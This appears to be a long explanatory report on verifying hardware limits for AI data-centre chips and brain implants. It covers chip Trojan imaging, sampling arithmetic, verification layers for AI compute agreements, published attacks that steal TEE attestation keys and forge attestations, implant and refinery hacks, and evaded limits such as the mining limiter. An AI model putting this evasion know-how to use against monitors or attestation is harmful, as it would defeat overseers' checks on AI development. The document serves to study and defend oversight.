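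Formal proof takes a lot of skilled work, which Baker and colleagues hope AI will reduce. Formal proof already suits a small permanent circuit, such as the pacemaker enforcer. Nobody has a comparable method for the AI model that sends the commands, because nobody can write a full specification of what the model should do.

### Photographing the chip

A factory can still build a chip that differs from its design. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry, and it may do nothing until a particular signal activates it. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether microscope images could reveal such changes in four generations of chips, with feature sizes from 90 down to 28 nanometres (nm).

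Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) describes a test in which a red team made ten changes to each chip's design files and a blue team tried to find them. The red team altered the files because nobody can rewire a finished chip. Each change added or replaced a cell, a small group of transistors that performs one logical operation. The blue team, which did not know where the changes were, milled and etched away the back of each chip, took several thousand images with an electron microscope and used software to compare the cells with the design file.

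| Generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. It wrongly flagged 517 of 3.41 million cells, about 0.015%, which is few enough for a person to check by hand. Dust and debris caused 161 of these false alarms. The three changes it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, and the researchers expect a better microscope and better software to help.

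A real saboteur might hide changes better than the red team, which placed its changes at random. The comparison covered the type of cell at each position, so it might not reveal a change to the wiring alone. Puschner and colleagues also assumed that the original design contained no Trojan. If it did contain one, the chip would match the design file and the comparison would not detect the Trojan.

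The method is much harder to apply to AI chips. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors, thousands of times more than any chip in the study, and much smaller features. At the false-alarm rate of the 28 nm chip, checking a billion cells would produce about 245,000 false alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest imaging only the security circuit and dividing the work among many microscopes.

The circuit that enforces an implant's charge ceiling is a better candidate for imaging. It could be as small as the pacemaker enforcer, and a maker could have it built with 65 nm technology, where the blue team found every change with few false alarms. But imaging destroys the chip, so an inspector can't image the one that goes into the patient.

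### Checking a random sample

Inspectors can examine some devices and draw conclusions about the rest. If someone has altered a fraction p of the devices and an inspector checks n at random, the chance of finding at least one altered device is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the devices are altered, a randomly chosen device has a 99% chance of being unaltered. The chance that 300 checks all miss the altered devices is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so an inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are altered, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks for the same confidence. The number of checks needed for 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the fraction altered.

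| Altered chips in a fleet of 100,000 | Share of the fleet | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 1% | About 300 |
| 100 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.001% | 95,000 |

In a large fleet, the number of checks needed to detect tampering depends on the share of chips altered and hardly at all on the fleet's size. Violations that need many chips are therefore easier to detect. If a developer altered 5,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 for a secret training run, about 60 checks would probably expose it, because 5% of the chips would be altered.

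Destructive checks are expensive and slow. At $30,000 per H100, the price Baker and colleagues use, destroying 300 chips would cost $9 million. The blue team needed 40 hours to image and analyze its 28 nm chip. Even at that rate, 300 chips would keep one microscope busy for about 500 days. Tamper-evident seals allow larger samples, because an inspector can check a seal and leave the chip in use. The sealed case proposed for FlexHEG could serve this purpose. Inspectors could then check thousands of seals and send a few dozen chips to the microscope.

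The arithmetic holds only if the inspector chooses the sample from a complete list, the owner can't swap devices beforehand, and the checks are reliable. If inspectors notice only half of all alterations, they need about 600 checks instead of 300. If they wrongly flag 1% of untouched devices, 300 checks will produce about three false alarms, so one suspicious seal is weak evidence of cheating. Baker and colleagues recommend asking for an explanation first, then investigating further, and only later demanding a pause or imposing penalties.

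Ansari considers physical inspection feasible today but labour-intensive, and notes that it can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding level of AI auditing in the survey combines short-notice visits with destructive tests of sampled hardware, but its proposers do not think it is feasible yet.

A patient can't learn from sampling whether their own implant is safe. An attacker with a single target needs to alter only one device, which is the case in the bottom row of the table. After surgery, nobody can inspect a seal on the implant without another operation. Sampling at the factory is still worthwhile because it can expose sabotage of a whole production run.

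A hospital could also make it harder to target a particular patient. If it kept 20 identical implants and picked one at random during the operation, an attacker who had altered one would have a 5% chance of reaching the patient. Altering all 20 would guarantee that the patient received an altered implant, but would make the attack easier to find by testing a sample. Before implanting the device, staff could connect it to a test circuit and request pulses above the ceiling. This would catch a missing or faulty ceiling, but not a Trojan triggered by a signal the staff did not send.

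### Six layers for AI data centres

The hardest claim to verify is often that a developer has declared all its AI chips, because it could obey a rule on the declared chips and break it on others. Baker and colleagues study this problem for agreements between rival states, and consider only work that uses thousands of AI chips for months. Their paper draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, and had not been formally peer reviewed when RAND released it in July 2025.

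One paper proposes six layers of verification to let an inspector establish that the declared work happened as described and had the required properties, that declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centres. It argues that each layer, if fully developed, could cover all four points alone.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips keep signed records of their own work | Flawed chips may need replacing |
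| Network taps | Separate devices record samples of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much work the chips did | The analysis is an unsolved technical problem |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully |
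| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence with spies, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The sensors are paired with a method called partial re-execution. The developer declares what its chips computed, and a separate group of trusted computers repeats random segments to check that the results roughly match. The sensor readings then show whether the declared work accounts for all the power the data centre used. Researchers still need reliable ways to detect code and data designed to defeat the re-execution check.

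Several imperfect layers could be strong together. If each of the six independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98%. But a government that controls the chip factory, the data centre and the police could probably weaken several layers at once. Baker and colleagues also point out that a violator will choose whichever part of the problem the inspectors cover worst. For example, even excellent monitoring of declared data centres achieves little if nobody is looking for hidden ones.

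The three technical layers are expected to stay possible to get around until research advances substantially. The three that rely on people could start sooner, although nobody knows how well they would work.

Baker and colleagues are most cautious about security features inside the AI chips, and identify six obstacles to trusting them. Two concern the industry's record. Earlier security features have often failed, although some, such as those in iPhones, have improved. Chip companies also rarely ask leading outside experts to attack their products, and seldom pay more than $100,000 for a report of even a critical hardware flaw.

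The other four obstacles are harder to remove. Adding security can slow a chip down or delay its release. The inspector may not trust the companies that designed and built the chip. The chip's owner controls the building and network around it. A flaw in the circuitry usually can't be repaired after manufacture, so the chips may have to be replaced, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

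Most of the technical layers would be of little use for brain implants, because they are designed to detect months of work on thousands of chips. Whistleblower programmes would transfer better. To hide an override in a stimulator, a maker would probably need several engineers to write, test and sign the software, and any of them could report it. Such programmes would not help against a saboteur who worked alone.

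### What inspection reveals

Inspectors need access to things that their owners have good reasons to keep secret, such as chip designs. Baker and colleagues note that thieves have reportedly already taken many leading AI chip designs, so disclosing them may do less harm. But publication would give the designs to every competitor, including those who hadn't stolen them. An implant maker could publish the charge ceiling and its connections to the electrodes while keeping the rest of the chip design private.

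AI models are harder to inspect because a copy of the model may be worth more than everything else the developer owns. One solution is to run the inspector's test inside a chip's TEE. The developer and the inspector both approve the test program in advance, and each supplies encrypted data. The chip then runs the program and releases only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined.

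If neither side trusts the chip, they can share control of a trusted cluster, a small group of computers in a guarded room. The inspector supplies and secures the computers, while the developer controls the room and what leaves it. If only a thousand pass-or-fail results leave, they contain at most 1,000 bits, while a model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each contains 8 trillion, so the developer can be confident that the inspector is not carrying the model away. The two sides may still disagree about the tests, because the developer can't tell what they are meant to extract without seeing them in advance, and seeing them would let it train the model to pass.

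For neural data, limiting the output to a few bits gives much less protection. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so 14 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it, and a single answer could reveal that someone has a particular disease. Inspectors could avoid using patients' recordings by testing a decoder with artificial signals or volunteers' data, then using attestation to check that the same decoder is running for patients. But a dishonest maker could build a decoder that detected the test signals and behaved well only for them.

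Inspectors' own records are also a risk. Bagley and colleagues argue that rules on how long to store neural data should take future decoders into account. An inspector who kept ten years of recordings to prove that a company had handled them properly would create the kind of archive that the limits on read access were meant to prevent. Storing digests instead of the recordings would usually be enough to show whether someone had altered a file.

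Verifying that a company has deleted a recording is much harder than verifying that an implant has a charge ceiling. An inspector can examine the ceiling, but a copy of a recording could be on any drive anywhere. Baker and colleagues chose to track AI chips partly because stored data takes up so little physical space. Attestation can show that an approved decoder received the recording and was programmed to delete it, but it can't rule out that someone copied the recording elsewhere first.

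Attestation can also compromise the patient's privacy. An implant that signs every answer with its own key gives anyone who can query it a permanent way to recognise the person carrying it. Direct anonymous attestation lets a chip prove that it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is, and an IETF draft describes how this method fits the standard attestation roles. An implant could use this method for routine checks and identify itself only to the patient's clinician, who would need to know which device it is to investigate a fault.

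## Have secure chips and implants withstood researchers' attacks?

Attestation is only as trustworthy as the secret key that signs it, and researchers have extracted such keys from current server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. In autumn 2025, university teams published three attacks on the TEEs in Intel and AMD processors. Intel's two TEEs are SGX, which protects part of a program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a server with others). AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP.

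| Attack | Target | Access needed | Equipment | Outcome | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on older servers | Physical | About $1,000 | Stolen attestation key, forged attestations | Intel: outside the threat model |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on older servers | Brief physical access | About $50 | Protected data read and changed on Intel, forged attestations on AMD | Both: outside the threat model |
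| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP on newer servers | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Stolen attestation keys, which also defeat NVIDIA's attestation | Intel and AMD: outside the threat model |

The TEE.fail researchers attacked the TEE in the server's main processor, which NVIDIA's protection relies on. They did not break into NVIDIA's AI chips themselves. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, an attacker with the stolen keys can run AI work without any TEE protection. The researchers told NVIDIA in June 2025. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that the company acknowledged the problem and was preparing a public statement.

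### What a forged attestation allows

Suppose an implant accepts a command only with proof that approved software produced it. Someone with a stolen attestation key could use any program to write the command "set the current to 2.6 mA" and sign a statement that the approved model wrote it. The signature would pass the implant's check. The implant's own limits on range, rate and cumulative change would still apply, so the forger could do no more than a misbehaving approved model could.

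Recordings have no such second safeguard. If the implant encrypts a recording for any chip that can attest to running the approved decoder, someone who forges the attestation can read the recording and keep a copy.

Each Intel processor has its own attestation key, so someone who steals a key can impersonate only one processor. However, Keysight's *Security Highlight* points out that a verifier can't tell whether a signature came from a stolen key. One undetected theft therefore casts doubt on every processor of the same type. An implant could reduce this risk by accepting only a short list of named processors, such as those in one hospital's data centre, because it would then reject signatures made with a key stolen from any other processor.

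A genuine attestation can also mislead. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research from July 2026 led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The team found that an attacker can redirect a connection so that a user checks a legitimate server but encrypts data for a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages with AI. The same attack could expose a patient's recordings to a compromised server.

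### Why makers exclude physical attacks

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results. Intel says its memory encryption gives limited secrecy against someone with physical access and does not stop that person from altering or replaying data. Because it published this limit in 2021, Intel did not register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. In *TEE.fail* (2025), it takes the same position on that later attack. AMD announces no fixes for Battering RAM or TEE.fail in its advisories, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

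The exclusion has an engineering reason. A server's processor has to encrypt hundreds of gigabytes of data a second, so makers chose a method fast enough to keep up. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending TEEs against physical attacks, concludes that removing the common weakness behind Battering RAM and TEE.fail requires changing the processor's hardware. Some newer Intel processors do have an optional mode that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

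The makers also expect data centres to keep attackers away from the servers. Intel advises anyone relying on an attestation to check how well the machine is physically protected, and says owners can prove which machines they control. *TEE Anchor* develops a similar idea, in which an organisation vouches for its machines.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, argues that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to protect against. One selling point is that customers need not trust the cloud company, whose staff can touch the servers. Keysight argues that excluding physical attacks made sense when the equipment cost millions of dollars, but not now that graduate students can build it on a small budget. The Battering RAM researchers told SecurityWeek that plausible attackers include rogue employees, technicians and police. Someone could also tamper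 with memory parts during manufacture or shipping.

The makers' position is reasonable for a hospital that runs a decoder on its own guarded servers and worries about outsiders. It is much less reasonable for limits that governments might place on AI companies, because the companies being restricted would also be the ones guarding the chips.

### Attacks and redesigns in 2026

In one of the most serious results of 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich found that a malicious cloud company, using only software, could read and change protected data on AMD servers and forge attestations. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time. AMD learned of it in August 2025 and, according to AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), released fixes for its main server processors that November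 and December, months before publication. AMD scored the flaw at 5.9 out of 10. In that score, AMD included damage to the integrity of protected systems but no loss of data secrecy, although the researchers could read the data.

The repair also shows attestation working as intended. An updated AMD processor includes its new firmware version in its attestation, so a verifier can refuse machines that still have the flaw.

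In *TDXRay* (2026), Intel responds to a finding that a malicious cloud host could infer sensitive data from inside TDX, and says developers can prevent this by following its guidance on side channels. In August, Intel (2026) released firmware for TDX flaws it rated as high severity. In March, a researcher claimed to have extracted a key that protects the SGX keys of some older, low-cost processors. Intel (2026) replied that the work built on flaws it had already addressed, and that the researcher had physical access to the machines, which lacked current fixes.

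The DDRop attack, published in September, again combined software control of a server with brief physical access. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the equipment cost under $200. The researchers took full control of virtual machines protected by Intel TDX and forged attestations. The effect on AMD was more limited. Intel and AMD both said the attack was outside their threat models, and the researchers said no simple software patch could fix it.

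Makers sometimes fix flaws that physical attacks exploit. In August, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) described a physical attack that could let an attacker run code on the processor's security component. AMD called it outside the threat model but supplied firmware updates. Whether a maker repairs a flaw seems to depend at least partly on whether a firmware update can fix it.

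AMD is also developing hardware that senses physical attacks. Its Versal TR chips have a second chip bonded over the back of the main one, and they will not start if someone removes or tampers with the second chip. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, samples are due in the second half of 2027, and AMD says that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. The chips are reconfigurable and meant for customers such as defence and finance companies, and they will not replace the processors in the attacks above. The second chip also protects the main chip itself, whereas Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop all exploited the connection between the processor and its memory.

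Intel plans to drop SGX after its next generation of server processors and focus on TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* notes that Intel does not give security as the reason. Support for existing machines will continue into the early 2030s. An implant could outlast that support, so its maker should not tie it permanently to one company's TEE.

### From one server to thousands

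A single successful attack disproves a claim that nobody can extract a key, but it does not show that someone could repeat the attack on thousands of machines or avoid being caught. Researchers work on machines they control, with no guards, cameras or seals to get past.

Schneier quotes a report that the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes. Repeating it on 100,000 servers would take 5,000 hours, not counting the time to reach each machine. It would also take many technicians, which makes secrecy harder. But if the verifier doesn't check that each machine signs with its own key, a cheat could use one stolen key to produce attestations for the whole fleet. A verifier can prevent this by keeping a register of machines and their keys, which would force the cheat to steal many keys.

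The difficulty of attacking many servers does not protect a single patient, because one server may be enough to get that person's recordings.

The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful forgery looks like a valid attestation and victims may have no reason to investigate.

### Pacemakers, insulin pumps and neurostimulators

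In 2008, researchers from two American universities and a Boston hospital took control of a Medtronic heart defibrillator by radio. They read patient data, changed the settings and made the device deliver a shock. Their equipment was worth about $30,000 and sat a few centimetres from the defibrillator on a laboratory bench. Medtronic replied that it knew of no such attack on a patient in more than 30 years of using radio links.

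Researchers next attacked insulin pumps, which patients usually wear outside the body. Schroder and colleagues credit a team led by Li with the first remote attack on one, in 2011. They also cite later work showing that an attacker could make a pump deliver a lethal overdose or stop a pacemaker from stimulating the heart. In 2018, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium reported that a commercial neurostimulator had no effective protection on its radio link. They could send it their own commands at close range with inexpensive equipment.

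These findings eventually led to action by regulators. The main notices from the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concern flaws that someone nearby could exploit by radio:

| Year | Device | What an intruder could do | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in the United States | Change the pacing or drain the battery | Firmware update at a clinic |
| 2019 | Medtronic defibrillators | Read data or change settings | Monitoring, then software updates |
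| 2019 | Older Medtronic MiniMed insulin pumps | Change the insulin dose | Recall and replacement, because the pumps could not be updated adequately |
| 2022 | Medtronic MiniMed 600 insulin pumps | Deliver too much or too little insulin | Advice to switch off a remote-dosing feature |

The pacemaker case shows why regulators don't order every possible fix at once. Abbott estimated from earlier updates that the new firmware had a 0.003% chance of completely disabling a pacemaker, which would affect about 14 of the 465,000 patients. The FDA advised patients to discuss the update with their doctors and recommended against removing the pacemakers as a precaution.

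Some flaws come from components that many makers share. Schroder and colleagues mention FDA warnings about URGENT/11, a set of 11 flaws that allowed remote takeover of some medical devices, and about SweynTooth, which affected Bluetooth connections. A BCI maker that buys its Bluetooth software from a supplier could inherit such a flaw even if its own code is sound.

No malicious attack on a patient through an implant appears to be publicly documented. In the 2017 and 2019 notices, the FDA said it knew of no patient harmed through the flaws. Such attacks are probably very rare, given how many people have had heart implants over several decades. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because investigators have little to examine if a device keeps no log of rejected or unusual commands. A doctor could also easily mistake an attack for a worn-out battery or a failing electrode.

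The record also provides little evidence about future BCIs. Criminals have few ways to make money from heart implants, whereas a BCI holds recordings that someone might buy. Schroder and colleagues cite a suggestion that an intruder could move from one connected implant to another in the same patient, but this is a prediction rather than a demonstrated attack.

### What certified security modules have resisted

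Hardware security modules have the strongest record of withstanding attacks. They are small computers in sealed cases that store secret keys for banks and other organisations. Accredited laboratories test them against an American standard, now called FIPS 140-3, which has four levels. Level 1 requires little physical protection, and level 2 requires seals or coatings that reveal tampering. At level 3, the module must erase its secrets when someone opens its cover. At level 4, it must detect attempts to get in from any direction and protect itself against abnormal temperatures and voltages.

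Petrie and Aarne observed that nobody had publicly broken the four devices then at the top level. This is encouraging because these devices protect valuable secrets. However, only a few specialists have the equipment and motive to attack them, and those who succeed may not publish.

A certificate covers a particular version of the hardware and firmware, and may not cover the software that customers run on it. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton at the University of Cambridge extracted bank keys from an IBM 4758, a module whose hardware was certified at the highest level then available. They did this without opening the case, by exploiting a flaw in IBM's banking software, which the certificate did not cover. The attack required about 20 minutes of an insider's access and roughly $1,000 of equipment. IBM corrected the software.

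Testing can also miss flaws in the parts it does cover. In 2024, the French company NinjaLab copied a secret key from a YubiKey, a small device that people use to log in to their accounts. The attack required physical access and about $11,000 of equipment. The flaw was in software from the chipmaker Infineon. According to NinjaLab, it had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme in which laboratories attempt attacks themselves. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, replaced the software in new devices but could not update those already sold.

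An implant is too small to hold the kind of security module that banks use, but its maker can use one to guard the key that signs software updates. The module can sit in a locked building with a permanent power supply, and a thief who opened its case would probably destroy the key. But an employee with permission to use the module could have it sign a harmful update without opening it.

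## How have mandatory hardware limits fared in use?

Laboratory attacks show that a skilled team can defeat a limit on a machine it controls. In ordinary use, whether a limit holds also depends on what people stand to gain, who checks on them and how carefully they follow procedures. Four limits offer some evidence: the recorders that log lorry drivers' hours in the European Union, NVIDIA's 2021 restriction on cryptocurrency mining, the safety controllers of a Saudi refinery, and the coded locks on nuclear weapons.

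Four selected cases cannot show how often these limits fail. Well-known failures are easier to find than limits that quietly worked, so the sample overstates the failure rate, although the absence of undetected evasion from the record has the opposite effect.

### Lorry drivers' hours

EU rules generally allow a lorry driver to drive nine hours a day. A tachograph, a recorder installed in the vehicle, logs driving and rest. It can't stop a lorry whose driver has exceeded the limit, so its security features only make false records difficult to produce and easy to detect. According to the European Commission, drivers must insert a personal card with a microchip before they set off, and the card stores at least 56 days of their activity.

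The haulier has the lorry for years and can work on it in private. A driver who spends 11 hours at the wheel while the tachograph records nine covers about a fifth more distance that day. To deter this, approved workshops inspect tachographs at least every two years, and governments must check at least 3% of the days that drivers work, either at the roadside or at company premises. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)405* (2024) reproduces the official figures:

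| | 2019–2020 | 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Working days checked | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| Offences found | 2.25 million | 3.03 million |
| Share involving recording equipment | 9% | 12% |
| Officers trained to analyse digital records | 20,058 | 17,081 |
| Sets of equipment for analysing records | 13,031 | 8,336 |

If every working day had an independent 4.7% chance of being checked, a driver who cheated on 20 days would have a 62% chance of having at least one of those days checked. The real chance is probably lower, because inspectors often read weeks of one driver's records at once and none of another's. They may also miss the manipulation.

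The 2021–2022 figures imply about 364,000 equipment offences, or about one for every 300 days checked. This was roughly 80% more than in the previous period, although the number of days checked rose by only 3%. These totals don't separate deliberate manipulation from faulty or misused equipment, and some countries did not sort their offences by type. Part of the increase may come from a shift towards checks at company premises, where inspectors found 3.81 offences per 100 days, compared with 2.11 at the roadside. An earlier Commission report did find manipulation rising relative to other roadside offences, according to a European Parliament summary.

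The EU has since redesigned the device. The first "smart" tachographs appeared in newly registered vehicles in June 2019, according to the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2023). They record the vehicle's position by satellite at certain times and can send signs of possible manipulation to inspectors by short-range radio. Inspectors can then choose which vehicles to stop, as EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2024)405* (2024) explains. All member states were due to have the equipment for this by 19 August 2024, but trans.info's *EU-wide remote tachograph implementation delayed in some countries* (2024) reports that some were late.

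Targeting inspections makes sense when fewer officers can analyse the records. But drivers whose manipulation triggers no warning are then less likely to be checked, and the results no longer show how common cheating is. In one coordinated EU operation, inspectors checked 368 vehicles and found 376 infringements, and only 56 inspections were clean, trans.info reports. Some of these checks were part of existing investigations, so the figures probably exaggerate the problem among ordinary hauliers.

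Replacing old devices takes a long time. New lorries have had to carry digital tachographs since 2006, yet 17% of the vehicles checked at the roadside in 2021–2022 did not have one. To avoid the same delay with the latest design, the EU required cross-border hauliers to fit it to existing lorries by August 2025.

### Cryptocurrency mining

Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum used graphics cards to perform calculations that earned them new coins. In early 2021, an NVIDIA RTX 3090 could earn about $15 a day, and miners were buying cards by the pallet (Smith and Cutress, 2021, *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*). That left fewer cards for gamers.

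Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that the driver for NVIDIA's new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve the mining speed. NVIDIA also introduced a separate product line for professional miners, so the limit served the company's business as well as its gaming customers.

Buyers owned their cards, nobody inspected them, and removing the limit carried no official penalty. The limit did not apply to the RTX 3090, but that card's earnings suggest how much miners stood to gain by removing the limit from other cards. Halving those earnings would cost a miner with 1,000 cards about $7,500 a day, and one working method of removal would recover the loss on all 1,000.

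TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* quotes NVIDIA as saying that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and its firmware prevented users from removing the limiter. In March 2021, however, NVIDIA accidentally released a test driver that switched the limiter off in some configurations. It withdrew the driver, but copies remained online, and the handshake did not stop owners from using them because the driver was genuine.

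NVIDIA put a revised mining limiter in later cards. By August 2021 mining software had recovered much of their lost speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that it said restored all of it. Four months later, Ethereum stopped using mining, which removed the reason for the limit.

Even an intact limiter may not have deterred many buyers. Broekhuijsen reported in *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* that the RTX 3060 could still earn up to $7 a day with the lock in place. At that rate, it would repay its $329 list price in 47 days, before electricity costs.

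### Safety controllers at a refinery

A refinery's safety controllers are separate computers that shut equipment down when conditions become dangerous, much as the pacemaker enforcer overrules a faulty pacemaker. In 2017, attackers installed malware now known as Triton on Schneider Electric safety controllers at a refinery on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, which E&E News identifies as Petro Rabigh.

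The attackers worked remotely. Each controller in the plant had a physical key switch with a "PROGRAM" position for installing new software. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), a US government advisory, confirms that the malware worked only when the switch was in that position. At least six controllers were infected, and E&E News reports that the attackers could overwrite only those that staff had left in program mode.

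Money does not seem to have been the motive. Control of the safety system would have let the attackers turn a fault elsewhere in the plant into an explosion or a release of toxic gas. In 2021, American prosecutors indicted an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute, alleging that he and others targeted the refinery from May to September 2017 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*). No court has tested the allegations.

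Staff could have discovered the intrusion in June, when a safety controller shut down part of the plant, but Schneider's specialists examined the controller on site and in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. A second shutdown in August led investigators to the malware. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), bugs in the malware had caused several controllers to detect an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state. The plant was down for more than a week, but Schneider said nobody was harmed.

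SecurityWeek reports that Schneider also argued the attack would have failed if the plant had followed the company's advice to keep the controllers out of program mode. This is probably correct, although Schneider had an interest in making the argument because the attackers exploited a flaw in its controllers. The switch was a real hardware limit, but it worked only if somebody remembered to turn the key back. ICS-CERT recommends locked cabinets and an alarm on operators' screens whenever a controller is in program mode, and the FBI also recommends regular audits of the keys.

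Turning the controller's key back later would not have removed the attackers. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), an analysis by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, found that an infected controller accepted the attackers' commands whatever the position of its key switch. The attackers might have kept their access for much longer with better-written malware.

Schneider released a corrected version of the controller in June 2018. Almost four years later, the FBI warned that older versions were still in use and open to a similar attack.

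### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. The United States was placing weapons at allied bases in Europe, and officials feared that an ally, a rogue officer or a thief might use one without the president's permission. The lock, called a permissive action link, prevents the weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Early versions were mechanical combination locks, while later ones sit deep inside the weapon and block further attempts after several wrong codes.

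The armed forces hold a nuclear weapon for decades, but the people who guard it do not normally have the code to its lock. A hostile state might spend almost anything to defeat the lock, because a thief could gain a working weapon. The military therefore guards each weapon and records where it is, so the lock only needs to delay a thief until the guards can recover the weapon.

No public record exists of anyone bypassing one of these locks on a stolen weapon. This is weak evidence that the locks work, because hardly anyone has had the chance to try and a government would probably keep a failure secret. There are also no public figures on how the locks perform in tests.

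Bruce Blair, who was a launch officer for American Minuteman missiles in the 1970s, wrote in 2004 that the air force had set a similar launch code to eight zeros because commanders feared that a secret code would delay a launch. The air force has denied using that code. If Blair was right, the limit was in place for years but restricted no one in the launch centre.

### What made the difference?

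Five features help to explain the different outcomes:

| Case | Who has the device, and for how long | Gain from cheating | Can one success spread to all devices? | Is inspection random? | Repair after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tachograph | Haulier, for years | More driving each day | Only with work on each vehicle | Partly, but increasingly targeted | New design, with compulsory replacement for some lorries |
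| Mining limiter | Card's owner, indefinitely | Up to double the mining speed | Yes, by download | No inspection | Revised limiter in later cards only |
| Refinery controllers | Refinery, for years; attackers had remote access for months | Power to cause a disaster | Only to similar controllers that attackers can reach in program mode | No random checks reported | Corrected version, but many plants kept the old one |
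| Weapon locks | Armed forces, for decades; a thief might have hours | A usable nuclear weapon | Unlikely if the codes differ | Constant guarding instead of sampling | The military can recall and refit weapons |

The size of the gain from defeating a limit does not explain much by itself. The mining limiter failed even though each card was worth only a few dollars a day, while the weapon locks have no known failure even though the gain would be enormous. The limiter's main weakness was that owners could share a solution for free and use it without fear of inspection. Someone cheating a tachograph has to alter each vehicle and keep passing inspections. These obstacles may limit cheating but have clearly not ended it.

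The refinery and the missile allegation also show that a limit can fail without anyone defeating the technology. Staff left a switch open or, if Blair was right, commanders chose a useless code, because the limit got in the way of their work. A hospital could easily leave an implant's write access unprotected for the same reason.

### An implant under the same comparison

An implant stays in a patient for 12 to 15 years and a remote attacker never physically handles it, so the refinery is the closest case for write access. Whenever a clinician opens write access to adjust a stimulator, the implant is in something like program mode. The automatic time limit described earlier would close write access if the clinician forgot to. The refinery case suggests that the implant should also verify its software before the session ends, because closing write access does not remove anything installed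 while it was open.

Patients may have more reason to defeat an implant's limits than strangers, who usually have little to gain. Some people with diabetes sought out older Medtronic insulin pumps with a known security flaw because the flaw let them connect their own automated dosing software. A patient who wanted stronger stimulation might likewise welcome a way around the clinician's limit.

If the limit were in software, one successful bypass could spread to every implant of the same model, as happened with the mining cards. A limit in permanent circuitry would prevent this but would be harder to repair than a tachograph, which a haulier can replace in a workshop.

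Random inspection has no close equivalent after implantation, because a clinic could check the software and logs of randomly chosen patients' implants but not the circuitry.

The refinery comparison fails when the safety system intervenes, because the plant could shut down and lose a week's production, but a patient with Parkinson's disease needs the implant to keep stimulating the brain.

### A data-centre chip under the same comparison

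Like the owner of a mining card, the owner of an AI chip keeps it in a private building for years, but has far more money at stake. At $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $3 billion. A limit that halved their useful output would in effect idle $1.5 billion of hardware, so the owner could justify spending many millions of dollars to remove the limit.

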